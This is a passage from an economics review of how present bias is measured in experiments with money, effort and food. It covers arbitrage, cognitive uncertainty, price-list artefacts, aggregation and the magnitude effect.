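The wording had a large effect on choices. At zero interest, an arbitrageur takes all the money early, or pays all of it late, and earns interest in the meantime. Of those who chose when to receive money, 75% did so, compared with 14% of those who chose when to pay. Little was at stake, since a savings account paying 1% a year would earn less than two cents on $21 in four weeks. The results at high interest rates are more informative. When waiting four weeks earned 25% or 29%, far more than any bank pays, 18% of choices still split the money. Across all the interest rates, only a third of the students behaved consistently as arbitrageurs. The share was 46% in the standard version of the task and 24% among students who paid at both dates without first receiving a large sum. If the 46% had been comparing interest rates, a change of wording should not have lowered the share so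 much.

The same wording may affect present bias. Andreoni and colleagues found none in the standard version, as in Andreoni and Sprenger's original experiment. The estimate was largest for students who received $22 at the start and then chose when to pay it back, which resembles deciding when to do a chore. At an interest rate of 10%, they wanted to keep 41 percentage points more of the available money on the sooner date when that date was today. That figure is imprecise (p = 0.11), and the clearly significant result is an average of 16 points over all four groups. If the difference between versions is real, part of the contrast between money and effort comes from choosing between gains with money and between burdens with effort.

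### What choices over money predict

The failure of arbitrage removes one objection to money tasks, but it does not show that people treat a payment as well-being on the date it arrives. Defenders of these tasks therefore also cite evidence that the answers predict financial behaviour. Andreoni and colleagues point to the link between present bias and credit card debt, and to the savings experiment in the Philippines in which Ashraf, Karlan and Yin asked the same people about money, rice and ice cream. Impatience for the three rewards was correlated, but only the answers about money predicted who would accept the locked savings account.

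Answers to money tasks can predict saving without measuring time preference. A household that is short of cash will take early payments and save little, so answers could predict saving even if every household had the same β. In the Kenyan experiment with cash transfers, Alem and colleagues find that the power of money tasks to predict saving is consistent with differences in time preference between people, and they regard this as initial support for the usual practice.

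Andreoni and colleagues also cite brain-imaging studies, including an analysis of 87 publications that found substantial overlap between the brain areas involved in monetary rewards and those involved in rewards such as food. This overlap makes it plausible that a payment is attractive in itself. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that people may still discount money and food at different rates. They advise measuring discounting with effort when the policy concerns effort, and with money when it concerns personal finance.

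Different discount rates for different goods could be mistaken for present bias. If a person's discount factor δ is 0.98 for money and 0.88 for leisure, then over two dates leisure seems to be discounted by an extra factor of 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. A third date would separate the explanations, because a lower δ would apply the extra discount again between the second and third dates, while present bias would not.

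### Work on fixed dates

In effort experiments, subjects choose how much of a dull task to do on each date, usually for pay that arrives later on a fixed day, and then do the work. Because they can't deposit work in a bank as they can money, they experience the burden on the date they do the task.

In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had the same subjects divide units of work between two dates and, separately, divide money. The estimated β was 0.89 for effort and 0.99 for money, and only the effort estimate was significantly below 1. The study persuaded many economists that arbitrage was hiding present bias in money experiments. But as Andreoni and colleagues point out, its estimates of δ don't fit that account, because they imply an annual discount rate of about 5% for effort and 87% for money. If the subjects had been arbitraging, the rate for money should have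 been close to an interest rate at which they could borrow or save, and 87% is far too high.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked subjects how much transcription they would do at various piece rates, both ahead of time and on the day of the work, and estimated a β of 0.81 to 0.84. They also asked subjects to predict their later choices. These predictions implied a β of 1.00 to 1.01, so on average subjects foresaw none of their present bias. In the published version of their meta-analysis of convex time budgets, Imai and colleagues report a similar divide, with estimates close to 1 for money and an average of 0.88 for other rewards.

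### Effort and money in one experiment

In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) varied how immediate work and pay were in a three-day experiment. Participants recruited online transcribed strings of characters. On each screen they saw five wages, from 1p to 9p per job, and chose how many jobs to do at each, from 3 to 13. Each job required more transcriptions than the last, so 3 jobs took 6 transcriptions in total and 13 took 91. On day 1 participants chose work for all three days, on day 2 they chose again for days 2 and 3, and on day 3 they chose again for that day. The computer randomly picked one decision to carry out for each day's work. Participants received all their money, including a £5 bonus for finishing, on the evening of day 3.

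Because the payday is fixed, pay is in the future for anyone deciding on day 1 or 2 but not for anyone deciding on day 3. Write βₘ for present bias over money and βₑ for present bias over effort, and set δ to 1. The choices then depend on these weights:

| Decision | Weight on pay | Weight on work | Pay relative to work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 or 2, for work the same day | βₘ | 1 | βₘ |
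| Day 1 or 2, for work on a later day | βₘ | βₑ | βₘ/βₑ |
| Day 3, for work the same day | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the first ratio by the second gives βₑ, and dividing the first by the third gives βₘ. In the raw choices, with the time between work and pay held constant, participants assigned 14% more transcriptions to a later day than to the same day. Bringing the payment forward to the day of the decision made almost no difference.

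The estimates come from 80 people. Of the 138 recruits, 108 answered everything. Cerrone and colleagues dropped 7 of these because their answers never varied, and another 21 because their choices most often broke basic rules, such as the rule that people work more for a higher wage. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | β for effort | β for money | δ per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
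| One β for both | 0.71 (0.52 to 0.91) | 0.71 (same parameter) | 1.19 (1.00 to 1.39) |
| Separate β | 0.70 (0.51 to 0.90) | 0.95 (0.64 to 1.26) | 1.10 (0.90 to 1.29) |
| Separate β, δ set to 1 | 0.79 (0.65 to 0.93) | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.30) | 1 |

Forcing the same β on money and effort barely changes the estimate of β for effort, but it distorts δ. A β of 0.71 for money implies that participants would do much less same-day work on days 1 and 2, when the pay was still to come, than on day 3, but they did not. The estimate of δ rises to 1.19 to offset this, so that pay two days away has a weight of 0.71 × 1.19², or almost exactly 1. Taken literally, a δ of 1.19 means that participants give each further day in the future 19% more weight than the day before it.

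The restriction also makes people look more aware of their bias than they are. With one β, the estimates are 0.74 for the β participants expect to have and 0.71 for their actual β. With separate parameters, the corresponding estimates for effort are 0.80 and 0.70. A likelihood-ratio test rejects the restricted model (p < 0.01).

Cerrone and colleagues argue that Augenblick and Rabin's design mixes the two biases because it makes the same restriction. For estimates of β, the problem is smaller than their argument suggests. Augenblick and Rabin always paid after the work, so their data correspond to the first two rows of the table of weights, and dividing one ratio by the other cancels βₘ and leaves βₑ. The restriction matters more for predictions. People who predict how much same-day work they will choose tomorrow are predicting how much weight they will put on the later pay. This measures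 their awareness of bias over effort only if the two biases are equal.

The result for money is less certain than the result for effort. With δ estimated, the interval for βₘ runs from 0.64 to 1.26, which includes the estimate for effort. Estimating βₘ also relies on comparing same-day work on day 3 with same-day work on earlier days. If practice had made the task easier by then, or boredom had made it more unpleasant, the change would bias βₘ. Payment also arrived in the evening rather than immediately, and in Nairobi a delay until 6 p.m. was enough to bring β for money close to 1.

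Across individuals, present bias over effort and present bias over money had a correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because both estimates use the same-day choices from days 1 and 2. A person who happened to be tired on those days would appear more biased over both effort and money, so the correlation may overstate how far a single trait underlies the two biases.

### Money and snacks in Guiyang

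In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022) found that students who showed present bias for food did not show less of it for money. They should have shown less if arbitrage were the reason that money experiments find little present bias. The study included 697 students at four public high schools in Guiyang, China. In week 1 the students chose between bundles of rewards for weeks 2 and 5. In week 2 they made the same choices again, with the sooner part now due an hour after the session. The rewards were money, a healthy snack (pecans, raisins or almonds) and an unhealthy one (Skittles, M&M's or crisps), and each student received the outcome of one randomly drawn choice. Every bundle included something on both dates, so collecting the rewards was equally inconvenient whichever bundle a student chose. The sessions took place in class, and nobody dropped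 out.

The students took more on the sooner date when that date had arrived. At the median, the shift was 4 percentage points for money and 2 for each kind of food. Cheung and colleagues estimated β in two ways, with standard errors in brackets:

| Reward | β, logit on the six bundles offered | β, non-linear least squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 0.66 (0.04) | 0.85 (0.02) |
| Healthy food | 0.70 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.02) |
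| Unhealthy food | 0.72 (0.04) | 0.88 (0.02) |

The logit and least squares give different estimates of the size of the bias. The logit assumes only that students preferred the chosen bundle to the other five. Least squares treats it as the best point on the whole budget line, including the extreme allocations that the experiment left out. For money, the logit gives a δ of 1.08 per week and least squares gives 1.03, so the methods differ less on the total weight of a reward three weeks later (0.83 for the logit and 0.93 for least squares) than on β. Under either method, every β is well below 1 and the lowest is for money.

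Cheung and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that these students were arbitraging. At zero interest, an arbitrageur takes as much money as possible on the sooner date, but in week 1 the students put 53.5% on the later date. The interest rates were the same in both sessions, so an outside interest rate cannot explain why the choices changed. An expected cash shortage is also a poor explanation, because it would have affected the choices the students made in week 1 for week 2.

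Doubt about payment is a more serious possibility because it would look like present bias for both money and food. The students' trust in the experiment averaged 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, well below the level in San Diego and Nairobi, where nearly all subjects were confident. Since the design relies on revised choices, what students learned between the sessions could also have affected the estimate of β.

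These students were younger and poorer than those in most money experiments, and they were not at a research university. They also did not have to sign up and arrive on time, a requirement that Cheung and colleagues suspect selects people with good self-control. Most studies in developing countries have found present bias for money, though one of low-income Guatemalans did not. The sooner reward also came within an hour, unlike in most of the Californian experiments. Any of these differences could explain the low β for money, and the study cannot show which.

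The students' answers about money predicted drinking and grades at least as well as their answers about food. A student one standard deviation more present-biased over money was 4.4 percentage points more likely to drink alcohol and had grades 1.3 points lower out of 100, after controls for impatience, wealth, trust and other characteristics. For the healthy snack, the differences were 2.8 percentage points and 1.1 points. Present bias for one reward was moderately correlated with present bias for the others.

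### Displaced chores and tired subjects

Cheung and colleagues point out that subjects can arbitrage effort as well as money. An experimenter controls how much transcription a subject does today, but not what else the subject does. If the subject makes time for twenty minutes of transcription by moving twenty minutes of equally unpleasant housework to tomorrow, today is no more unpleasant than before. A present-biased person who can rearrange their chores this freely has no reason to put off the transcription, so their estimated β is 1. Effort experiments do find a β below 1, so people cannot be rearranging everything, but their true bias could be stronger than estimated.

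Unexpected tiredness has the opposite effect, because a subject who finds the work more tiring than expected asks for a higher wage on the day than in advance, as a present-biased person does. If some days turn out harder than expected and others easier, the surprises cancel in the average wage. But if people regularly underestimate how tired they will be, the error remains and resembles present bias that they fail to foresee. Practice before the first choice, which Cerrone and colleagues required, teaches subjects how dull the task is but not how they will feel on the day they work.

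Food has some of these problems too. Andreoni and colleagues note that choices about any single good measure discounting accurately only if its value does not depend on what else the person consumes, and a snack is worth less after a large lunch. Cheung and colleagues held the sessions at the same time of day in each school, and students' reported hunger did not differ between sessions. But almonds and Skittles keep for weeks, so students may not eat them on the day they receive them. A student who takes 40 Skittles today can eat half of them tomorrow.

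## Choice errors and pooled data that look like present bias

Few people can say offhand what $50 in seven months is worth to them today. If they start from a rough middle figure and adjust it too little for the length of the delay, their answers will vary less with the delay than their preferences do. *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2021) describes the typical answer as a weighted average of the person's true valuation and a default that is the same for every delay.

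Suppose an exponential discounter has a monthly δ of 0.96 and answers with a weighted average, putting 0.8 on the true valuation and 0.2 on a default of half the later payment. For a one-month delay, their answer is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.868 of the later payment.

| Delay | True weight | Answer | Monthly discount factor implied by the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.960 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
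| 2 months | 0.922 | 0.837 | 0.915 |
| 12 months | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.957 |
| 84 months | 0.032 | 0.126 | 0.976 |

This person has no present bias (β = 1), but looks far too impatient over one month and too patient over seven years, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Estimating β from the first two answers gives 0.868²/0.837 = 0.90.

A front-end delay avoids the error, because the answer for the postponed month is again 0.868 and the estimated β is 1. If the person's true β were 0.9, the answers for one and two months from today would fall to 0.791 and 0.764. The curve would then give a β of 0.82, and the front-end delay would give 0.91. The front-end delay estimate is slightly too high because the default also weakens the response to immediacy.

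### Splitting an interval

The same person discounts more when an interval is split. They give a payment two months later a weight of 0.837, but their answers for two separate one-month intervals compound to 0.868², or 0.753. No set of weights on dates can produce this pattern, which is called subadditive discounting. For a quasi-hyperbolic person with a βδ of 0.80 and a δ of 0.88, the weight on a payment in two months is 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.704, the product of the two one-month weights. Comparing the whole interval with its parts therefore separates a true discount function of any shape from answers that respond too little to the length of the interval.

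The comparison of a 24-month interval with its thirds comes from Read's *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (2001), which found strong subadditivity in all three of its choice experiments. Read and Roelofsma's *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting* (2003) then used matching, in which people name an amount instead of choosing from pairs. It again found subadditivity, and weak evidence that people were more patient about later intervals, but suggested that subadditivity alone could explain all the results.

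### Money that shrinks without a delay

These experiments leave open whether people have unusual time preferences or simply have trouble valuing delayed payments. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) separates the two by removing the delay. (The figures below come from the 2024 working-paper version.) In its "atemporal mirror", a subject chooses between a plain sum and, for example, $42 "shrunk" 12 times. Each shrinking leaves 96% of the previous amount, and the experimenter pays the result at once. The second option is therefore an immediate payment of $25.73, described in a complicated way. Anyone who values it differently loses money, whatever their time preference.

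Each of 500 people recruited online filled in 18 price lists about mirrors and 18 matching lists about delayed payments. Each mirror shrank the payment once for every month of delay in the matching list. The order of the two tasks was random, and the main comparison uses only the task each person did first. On every list, the sooner amount fell in $2 steps from the full later payment to $2. The mirror choices could earn a bonus, but the delay choices were hypothetical, so the study could ask about delays of up to seven years and tell people to assume that every payment was certain.

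Subjects undervalued money that had been shrunk a few times and overvalued money that had been shrunk many times. Their implied annual impatience fell by 5.1 percentage points for each additional 12 shrinkings, compared with 5.8 points for each additional year of real delay. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the mirrors gave a β of 0.85 and a δ of 0.96, each with a standard error of 0.01. The estimate of δ matched its true value, but the estimate of β implied substantial present bias in a task with no future payments. For the real delays, β was 0.77 and δ was 0.98.

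Subjects' answers to matching mirror and delay questions had a correlation of 0.34, after allowing for differences between the questions. Enke and colleagues note that this is about as high as the correlation between people's answers to identical delay lists several months apart. If everyone calculated the mirrors correctly, the correlation would be close to zero. The observed correlation suggests that some of the same errors affect both tasks, but we can't tell from it how much of the low β for delays those errors explain. General carelessness with price lists would also produce a correlation.

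### Uncertain answers and complicated wording

The second test measured errors in ordinary delay choices. After each list, subjects said how certain they were that their true valuation lay between the two rows where they had switched. Enke and Graeber call the subjects' reported doubt cognitive uncertainty. In one group, 645 people made hypothetical choices about money. In another, 500 people made choices about food-delivery vouchers and had a one-in-four chance of receiving one. Each voucher was valid for only seven days from its starting date. Subjects expressed some doubt about 75% of their money answers and 83% of their voucher answers.

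Everyone also answered two of the lists twice, and people in each group changed their answers on about 60% of the repeated lists. The estimates of β in the table have standard errors of 0.03 or less.

| Reward | All answers | Certain answers | Uncertain answers | Subjects who repeated both answers exactly | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money (hypothetical) | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
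| Vouchers (real) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Enke and colleagues describe people who are confident in their answers as nearly exponential discounters. That is fair for vouchers, but most economists would call a β of 0.87 present bias. Confidence was also not randomly assigned, so people who are sure of their answers may have different preferences from those who are not.

A third test therefore made the questions harder. Another 302 people answered hypothetical questions in which either the amounts or the dates were written as arithmetic problems. For example, $40 became "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12". Average uncertainty rose from 22% to 35%, and implied annual impatience fell by 8.8 points with each additional year of delay instead of 6.9. The estimated β fell from 0.76 to 0.72. These subjects also had a 25-second limit, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the arithmetic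 from that of time pressure.

Subadditivity followed a similar pattern. With the ordinary wording, implied annual impatience for hypothetical money was 8.6 points lower over one long interval than over its two halves, and the complicated wording nearly doubled this gap. In the mirrors, the gap was 9.9 points. In the regression for hypothetical money, subjects with no uncertainty still show a gap of 3.6 points (standard error 1.3), although Enke and colleagues attribute all subadditivity to errors and write that such subjects show none. For vouchers, the remaining gap is 1.1 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

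### The front-end delay result

Some lists compared the first half of an eight- or twelve-month period with the second half. Present bias should make people more impatient about the first half. The table shows how postponing both payments changed implied annual impatience, in percentage points:

| Task | Payment | Effect of a front-end delay | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed money, first experiment | Hypothetical | −4.2 | 1.9 |
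| Mirrors | Real, paid at once | +3.8 | 1.7 |
| Delayed money, second experiment | Hypothetical | −3.1 | 1.0 |
| Delayed vouchers | Real | −4.1 | 1.1 |

Delays produced a small effect in the direction of present bias, but mirrors produced the opposite effect. The effect for delays was unrelated to cognitive uncertainty, and complicated wording did not increase it. This suggests some present bias that valuation errors did not create, but much less than the curve implies. For example, a subject whose annual impatience over six months is 50% from today and 46% after a front-end delay has a β of about 0.96, whereas the β implied by the curve in the first experiment was 0.77.

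Enke and colleagues recommend using front-end delays to measure present bias over money, rather than relying on the shape of the curve. The result supports this advice, at least for errors that depend on the length of the interval, though distrust of the experimenter would still lower β in a study with real payments. The reversal in the mirrors suggests that this method could also understate present bias. If subjects make the same error with delays, the true effect in the first experiment would be nearer 8 points than 4.

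Present bias and errors can coexist. Enke and Graeber predicted in their preregistration that uncertainty would be unrelated to the front-end delay effect, and found this in their earlier data. When they fitted a model to those data, allowing for uncertainty improved the fit twice as much as allowing for present bias did, but the model still had to include present bias.

### Criticism of the mirror method

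Most of the criticism concerns a parallel study of risk, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024). Its subjects saw sets of 100 boxes, for example 10 boxes with $25 each and 90 empty ones. A lottery paid the amount in one randomly chosen box, while its riskless "mirror" paid the average of all the boxes, here $2.50. People overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones, as in many earlier experiments, and made similar errors with the mirrors.

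Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues replied in a comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that the design had confused people. Three-quarters of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. The rest mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern for lotteries. Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada how confusion could create the pattern. Someone who answers at random tends to give a value near the middle of the list, which is too high for 10% of $25 and too low for 90% of it. In these data, 21% of subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing the 10% above the 90%, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

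In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea argues that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among subjects who made no comprehension errors, mean valuations of mirrors still deviate in the usual direction, and errors on mirrors still predict behavior with lotteries. Oprea adds that the comprehension questions were meant to train subjects, who made fewer mistakes as they went.

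Both sides can be right about the numbers, since the typical careful subject may make no error while the remaining errors mostly go in one direction. That imbalance matters for estimating β, because a minority of confused subjects can lower an estimate from pooled answers. Simonsohn's mechanism also produces the hyperbolic curve at the start of this section, so it does not explain away the β of 0.85 in the mirrors. But it raises the possibility that mirrors confuse people more than ordinary questions about delay, in which case 0.85 exaggerates the error in other experiments.

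*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that subjects may mistake the mirror for the real task and apply their real preferences to it. In the paper's experiments on risk, people chose the seemingly safe option in 64% of one set of riskless tasks, where an unbiased person would choose it half the time. In a later experiment with a prominent reminder that the task involved no risk, the share was 56%. Choices between real lotteries hardly differed between the two experiments.

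If subjects in the discounting study read "shrunk 12 times" as "in 12 months", their answers would reflect time preference, and the β of 0.85 could be genuine present bias. Recovering the true δ does not rule this out, because Enke and colleagues set it at 0.96 to match their estimates from real delays. The front-end delay is more informative. Subjects became more patient when both payments were postponed. If they had treated mirrors as delays, they should also have become more patient when both options were shrunk further, but they became less patient. Some individuals may still have confused the tasks.

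Bernheim and colleagues also question whether low confidence reveals mistakes. When they asked people why they were not fully confident in a risky choice, the leading reason in half the cases was that they couldn't know what the chosen option would pay. By analogy, uncertainty about a delayed payment might partly reflect doubt that it will arrive, which would lower β for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of the choice. Enke, Graeber and Oprea checked that their subjects understood the difference between being unsure of a choice and doubting the payment. Doubt about payment would also have made the front-end delay effect larger among uncertain subjects, but they found no such relationship.

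In their reply, *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) asked a follow-up question of people who gave that leading reason. About three-quarters said they meant that not knowing the payoff made it hard to tell which option they preferred. Enke and Graeber accept that cognitive uncertainty does not reliably identify mistakes, but they defend the conclusion about discounting because it also rests on inconsistent repetitions, mirrors and the harder wording. They now suggest that some of these anomalies reflect imperfect knowledge of one's own preferences, rather than mistakes or unusual preferences. Whether the anomalies are mistakes or reflect this imperfect knowledge matters for welfare policy but changes little for measurement, because in either case the β from the curve is not an extra weight on the present.

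### The range of the list

If people who are unsure answer near the middle of a price list, the researcher's choice of list affects the estimate of β. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, derive this behavior from a model in which people easily rank the sums on the list but struggle to compare them with the delayed payment. As that comparison becomes harder, the expected switching row moves toward the center. In the limit, people learn nothing about where the payment belongs on the list, so every position seems equally likely and they value the payment in the middle.

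Suppose the exponential discounter from the start of this section now has a default at the center of whatever list they see, and the later payment is $50. On a list from $2 to $50, they answer $43.60 for a one-month delay and $42.06 for two months, which gives a β of 0.90. On a list from $40 to $50, they answer $47.40 and $45.86, which gives a β of 0.98. With a front-end delay, β is 1 as long as both pairs of dates use the same list. If the researcher uses the wide list for the pair that includes today and the narrow list for the postponed pair, the result is a false β of 43.60/47.40, or 0.92.

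A researcher can test for a pull to the center of the list by randomly giving subjects lists with different ranges. The switching amount should move with the range if subjects are pulled to the center, and stay the same if they follow their true preferences. The researcher can also fix both amounts and list different delays. A pull to the center of that list makes short acceptable delays look longer and long ones look shorter. An exponential discounter then seems more patient over short periods than over long ones, which is the reverse of the hyperbolic pattern.

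### Multiple switching and order

Many subjects switch back and forth within a price list, so the researcher needs a rule for estimating an indifference point from their answers. Suppose the later payment is $50 and the sooner amounts rise from $30 to $50 in $2 steps. Someone indifferent at $43 should wait in every row up to $42 and take the sooner payment from $44 on. If they also take the sooner payment at $34 by mistake, the researcher would estimate their indifference point at $33 using the first switch, but at $41 using the number of rows in which they took the sooner payment.

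A mistake above $44 does not affect the first switch. A mistake at $44 raises the indifference point by only $2, while a mistake lower down can reduce it by much more. Under that rule, random slips therefore tend to make people look less patient. If slips lower every indifference point by 5%, the curve's β also falls by 5%, because it is the square of one weight divided by another. A front-end delay comparison is unaffected because both amounts fall by the same percentage. If the sooner amounts run from high to low, using the first switch tends to make people look more patient and to raise the curve's β. Estimating β with both rules, or with the rows in both orders, shows whether slips are causing the result. Dropping people who switch more than once also removes these errors, but it changes the sample.

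Enke and colleagues' software allowed only one switch per list. This prevents visibly contradictory answers but doesn't make participants surer of their valuations, and they still gave a different answer on about 60% of repeated lists. Some of those answers may have differed by only one row, or $2.

The order of the lists can bias even a front-end delay comparison. If the lists that include today always come first, and people ask for 3% less for waiting after some practice, an exponential discounter will appear to have a β of about 0.97. Reversing the order would push the estimate above 1. If people instead copy their previous switching row, the two answers move together and real present bias becomes harder to detect. Randomizing the order balances out the effect of practice across subjects but not the copying. Comparing only the first list each person sees removes both but discards most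 of the data. Bernheim and colleagues similarly analyzed only the first block of tasks in one of their risk experiments because they found substantial order effects.

Repeating a list with the same dates early and late in a session measures drift directly, because β cannot explain a difference between two answers to the same question minutes apart. Repetition also shows how noisy the answers are, but it cannot detect an error that people make every time. For example, a subject who always switches halfway down the list gives the same answers both times, yet the curve gives this subject a β of 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5. People who always choose one end of the list also look consistent.

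### Averaging over people

A hyperbolic curve can appear even when nobody makes an error and nobody is present-biased. Suppose the sample consists of two exponential discounters with linear utility, whose monthly discount factors are 0.95 and 0.75:

| Delay | Weight, δ = 0.95 | Weight, δ = 0.75 | Average weight | Monthly factor implied by the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.85 |
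| 2 months | 0.903 | 0.563 | 0.733 | 0.86 |
| 12 months | 0.540 | 0.032 | 0.286 | 0.90 |

The impatient person gives almost no weight to a payment a year away, so nearly all of the average weight comes from the patient person. A quasi-hyperbolic curve through the one-month and twelve-month averages has a δ of 0.91 and a β of 0.94. If the longest delay is two years instead, β falls to 0.92, so the estimate depends on which delays the researcher included.

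In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Martin Weitzman made the general point that averaging over different constant discount rates produces an effective rate that falls with the horizon. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed in 2014 that a planner who adds up the utilities of people with different discount factors must be present-biased. For the two people here, the planner's weight falls by 15% over the first month and 14% over the second.

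A front-end delay avoids the problem if the researcher averages individual answers. Each person requires the same compensation for a month's wait whether it starts now or later, so the average sooner amount is 85% of the later payment in both cases and β is 1. But the planner does violate stationarity, because the planner's weights on later dates are averages.

Fitting the model separately to each person also solves the problem in this example and gives two people with a β of 1. Averaging the logarithms of their weights works too, because each person's logarithms fall in a straight line as the delay grows, but it requires that everyone answer the same questions. Individual estimates from a dozen or so answers are noisy. Random-coefficient estimation is a compromise that assumes δ and β vary across people according to some distribution, such as a normal one, and uses everyone's answers to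 estimate its average and spread. Estimates for people who provide little information are in effect pulled toward the average. Some of the bias can remain if the population consists of two separate groups and the model assumes a single bell curve.

Neither approach corrects errors within a person's own answers. Enke and colleagues fitted the model to each person's hypothetical delay choices and still found a lower β among people who were more uncertain and less consistent, with a rank correlation of −0.28. In the mirrors, every subject faced the same δ, so pooling could not have lowered β, yet 61% of the individual estimates of β were below 1.

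## What a check on stakes can show

People might answer more carefully, or more patiently, when more money is at stake. Researchers who find a β below 1 therefore often add that the result is robust to stakes, a phrase that covers three different checks:

| Check | What the researcher re-estimates | Result that would count against present bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger amounts | β at each amount, from a pair that includes today and a postponed pair | β well below 1 for small amounts and close to 1 for large ones |
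| Real and hypothetical payment | β in randomly assigned paid and unpaid groups | β below 1 in only one of the groups |
| Stakes as a regression control | One β from all the choices, with the amount as an extra variable | None, unless the regression lets β vary with the amount |

### The magnitude effect

People discount large amounts at lower rates than small ones, which economists call the magnitude effect. In Thaler's 1981 study, the median answers for a one-year delay implied an annual discount rate of 120% or 139% for $15, depending on the group of students, and 29% for $3,000. For $250, the three groups' rates ranged from 34% to 120%, so the medians are noisy. Thaler's questions were hypothetical, but the effect also appears with real money. *Discounting Behavior and the Magnitude Effect* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2013) reviews the evidence, including a paid experiment by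 Holcomb and Nelson with 101 business students. At an interest rate of 3% a day, 41% of the students waited a week when the amount was $5, and 79% did when it was $17.

Present bias does not explain differences in discounting between small and large rewards. As *Explaining the Fixed Cost Component of Discounting* notes, the present-bias parameter β takes the same percentage off every delayed reward, whatever its size.

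The usual utility functions don't explain why people look more patient about larger sums. With utility x^α and no background consumption, multiplying both payments by ten leaves the choice unchanged. With background consumption, curvature matters more for larger sums, so people should look less patient about them, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Utility could still explain the pattern if people take more of their other spending into account as the amounts grow. Someone with an α of 0.5 and a monthly δ of 0.88 who considers $50 due in a month in isolation would accept $38.72 today, or 77% of it. If the same person thinks of $500 as part of a much larger budget, their utility is nearly linear and they would ask for almost 88%.

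A fixed cost of waiting would also make people appear more patient at higher stakes, because $4 is 40% of $10 but only 4% of $100. Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2010), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, estimated that present bias took the form of a fixed cost of about $4 on average, and found little evidence for the quasi-hyperbolic form. But every question they asked included a payment today, so the $4 could be a premium people want for any wait rather than for giving up immediate money.

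Rounding may also explain some of that cost. Andersen and colleagues point out that the 27 subjects gave 95.6% of their answers in whole dollars. A person with an annual discount rate of 10% should want $10.04 in two weeks instead of $10 today. If they round up to $11, the implied annual rate is 249%. For $70 today, they should want $70.27, and rounding up to $71 implies a rate of 37%.

Finally, people may look at the difference in dollars. An extra $5 hardly seems worth a month's wait, while an extra $50 does, even if both are a 10% gain. If so, stating the gain as a percentage should weaken the effect, and *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect* reports that it does.

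None of these explanations requires β to vary with the amount. But the magnitude effect can distort the estimate of β if the researcher uses different amounts in the two pairs. Suppose someone without present bias gives a one-month delay a weight of 0.80 when $50 is at stake and 0.88 when $500 is. If the pair that includes today offers $50 and the postponed pair offers $500, the researcher will estimate β as 0.91.

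### Payment costs and payment risk at $500

Larger amounts can help to separate present bias from problems with payment. The subject who would pay $3 to avoid the trouble of depositing a cheque has a monthly δ of 0.88 and receives cash for payments today and cheques for later ones. For this subject, a $500 cheque next month is worth 0.88 × 497 = $437.36 today. In the postponed pair, it is worth as much as a $440.36 cheque a month earlier. The estimated β is therefore 0.993, compared with 0.93 when the later payment was $50. For the subject who sees a 5% risk that later payments never come, the two amounts are $418 and $440, so the estimated β is still 0.95.

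| Source of the low estimate | Estimated β at $50 | Estimated β at $500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True β of 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| $3 collection cost | 0.93 | 0.993 |
| 5% payment risk | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| $3 cost and 5% risk together | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Cash shortage ($56 to spend today, $100 on each later date, α = 0.8) | 0.91 | 0.95 |

With linear utility, a collection cost c and a payment risk p, the estimate is

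estimated β = β × (1 − p) × (1 − c/x),

where x is the sooner amount in the postponed pair. Changing x reveals c. It does not help with β and p, which appear only as a product at every amount. A researcher who raises the stakes can therefore detect a fixed cost, but a stable β of 0.95 is equally good evidence for mild present bias and for a 5% doubt about payment. The same goes for a preference for certainty that takes a fixed percentage off every delayed reward.

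The risk may not stay at 5% with larger payments. Subjects who trust a university to send $50 might be less sure that it will send $500, and if the risk they perceived rose to 8%, β would fall to 0.92.

An estimate of β that rises towards 1 as stakes increase also has several possible explanations. A collection cost, a cash shortage or the fixed psychological cost proposed by Benhabib and colleagues could have become negligible relative to the payment. Or the subject could still be present-biased but no longer show it in these choices. For example, a subject with a β of 0.7 may treat $50 as pocket money, which gives an estimate of 0.7, but compare $500 with the interest on a credit card, which gives an estimate of 1. Splitting the participation fee between the dates would remove the collection cost but not this arbitrage, so a researcher can separate those two explanations by varying both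 the amount and the payment procedure.

### Estimates at different amounts

Halevy's students in Vancouver also answered lists with a sooner payment of $10. The table gives the average extra return they required for a week's wait, and the β it implies with linear utility:

| Experiment and sooner payment | Pair that includes today | Postponed pair | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main experiment, $10 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 1.000 |
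| Main experiment, $100 | 3.7% | 4.2% | 1.005 |
| Robustness treatment, $10 | 6.2% | 6.0% | 0.998 |
| Robustness treatment, $100 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 0.999 |

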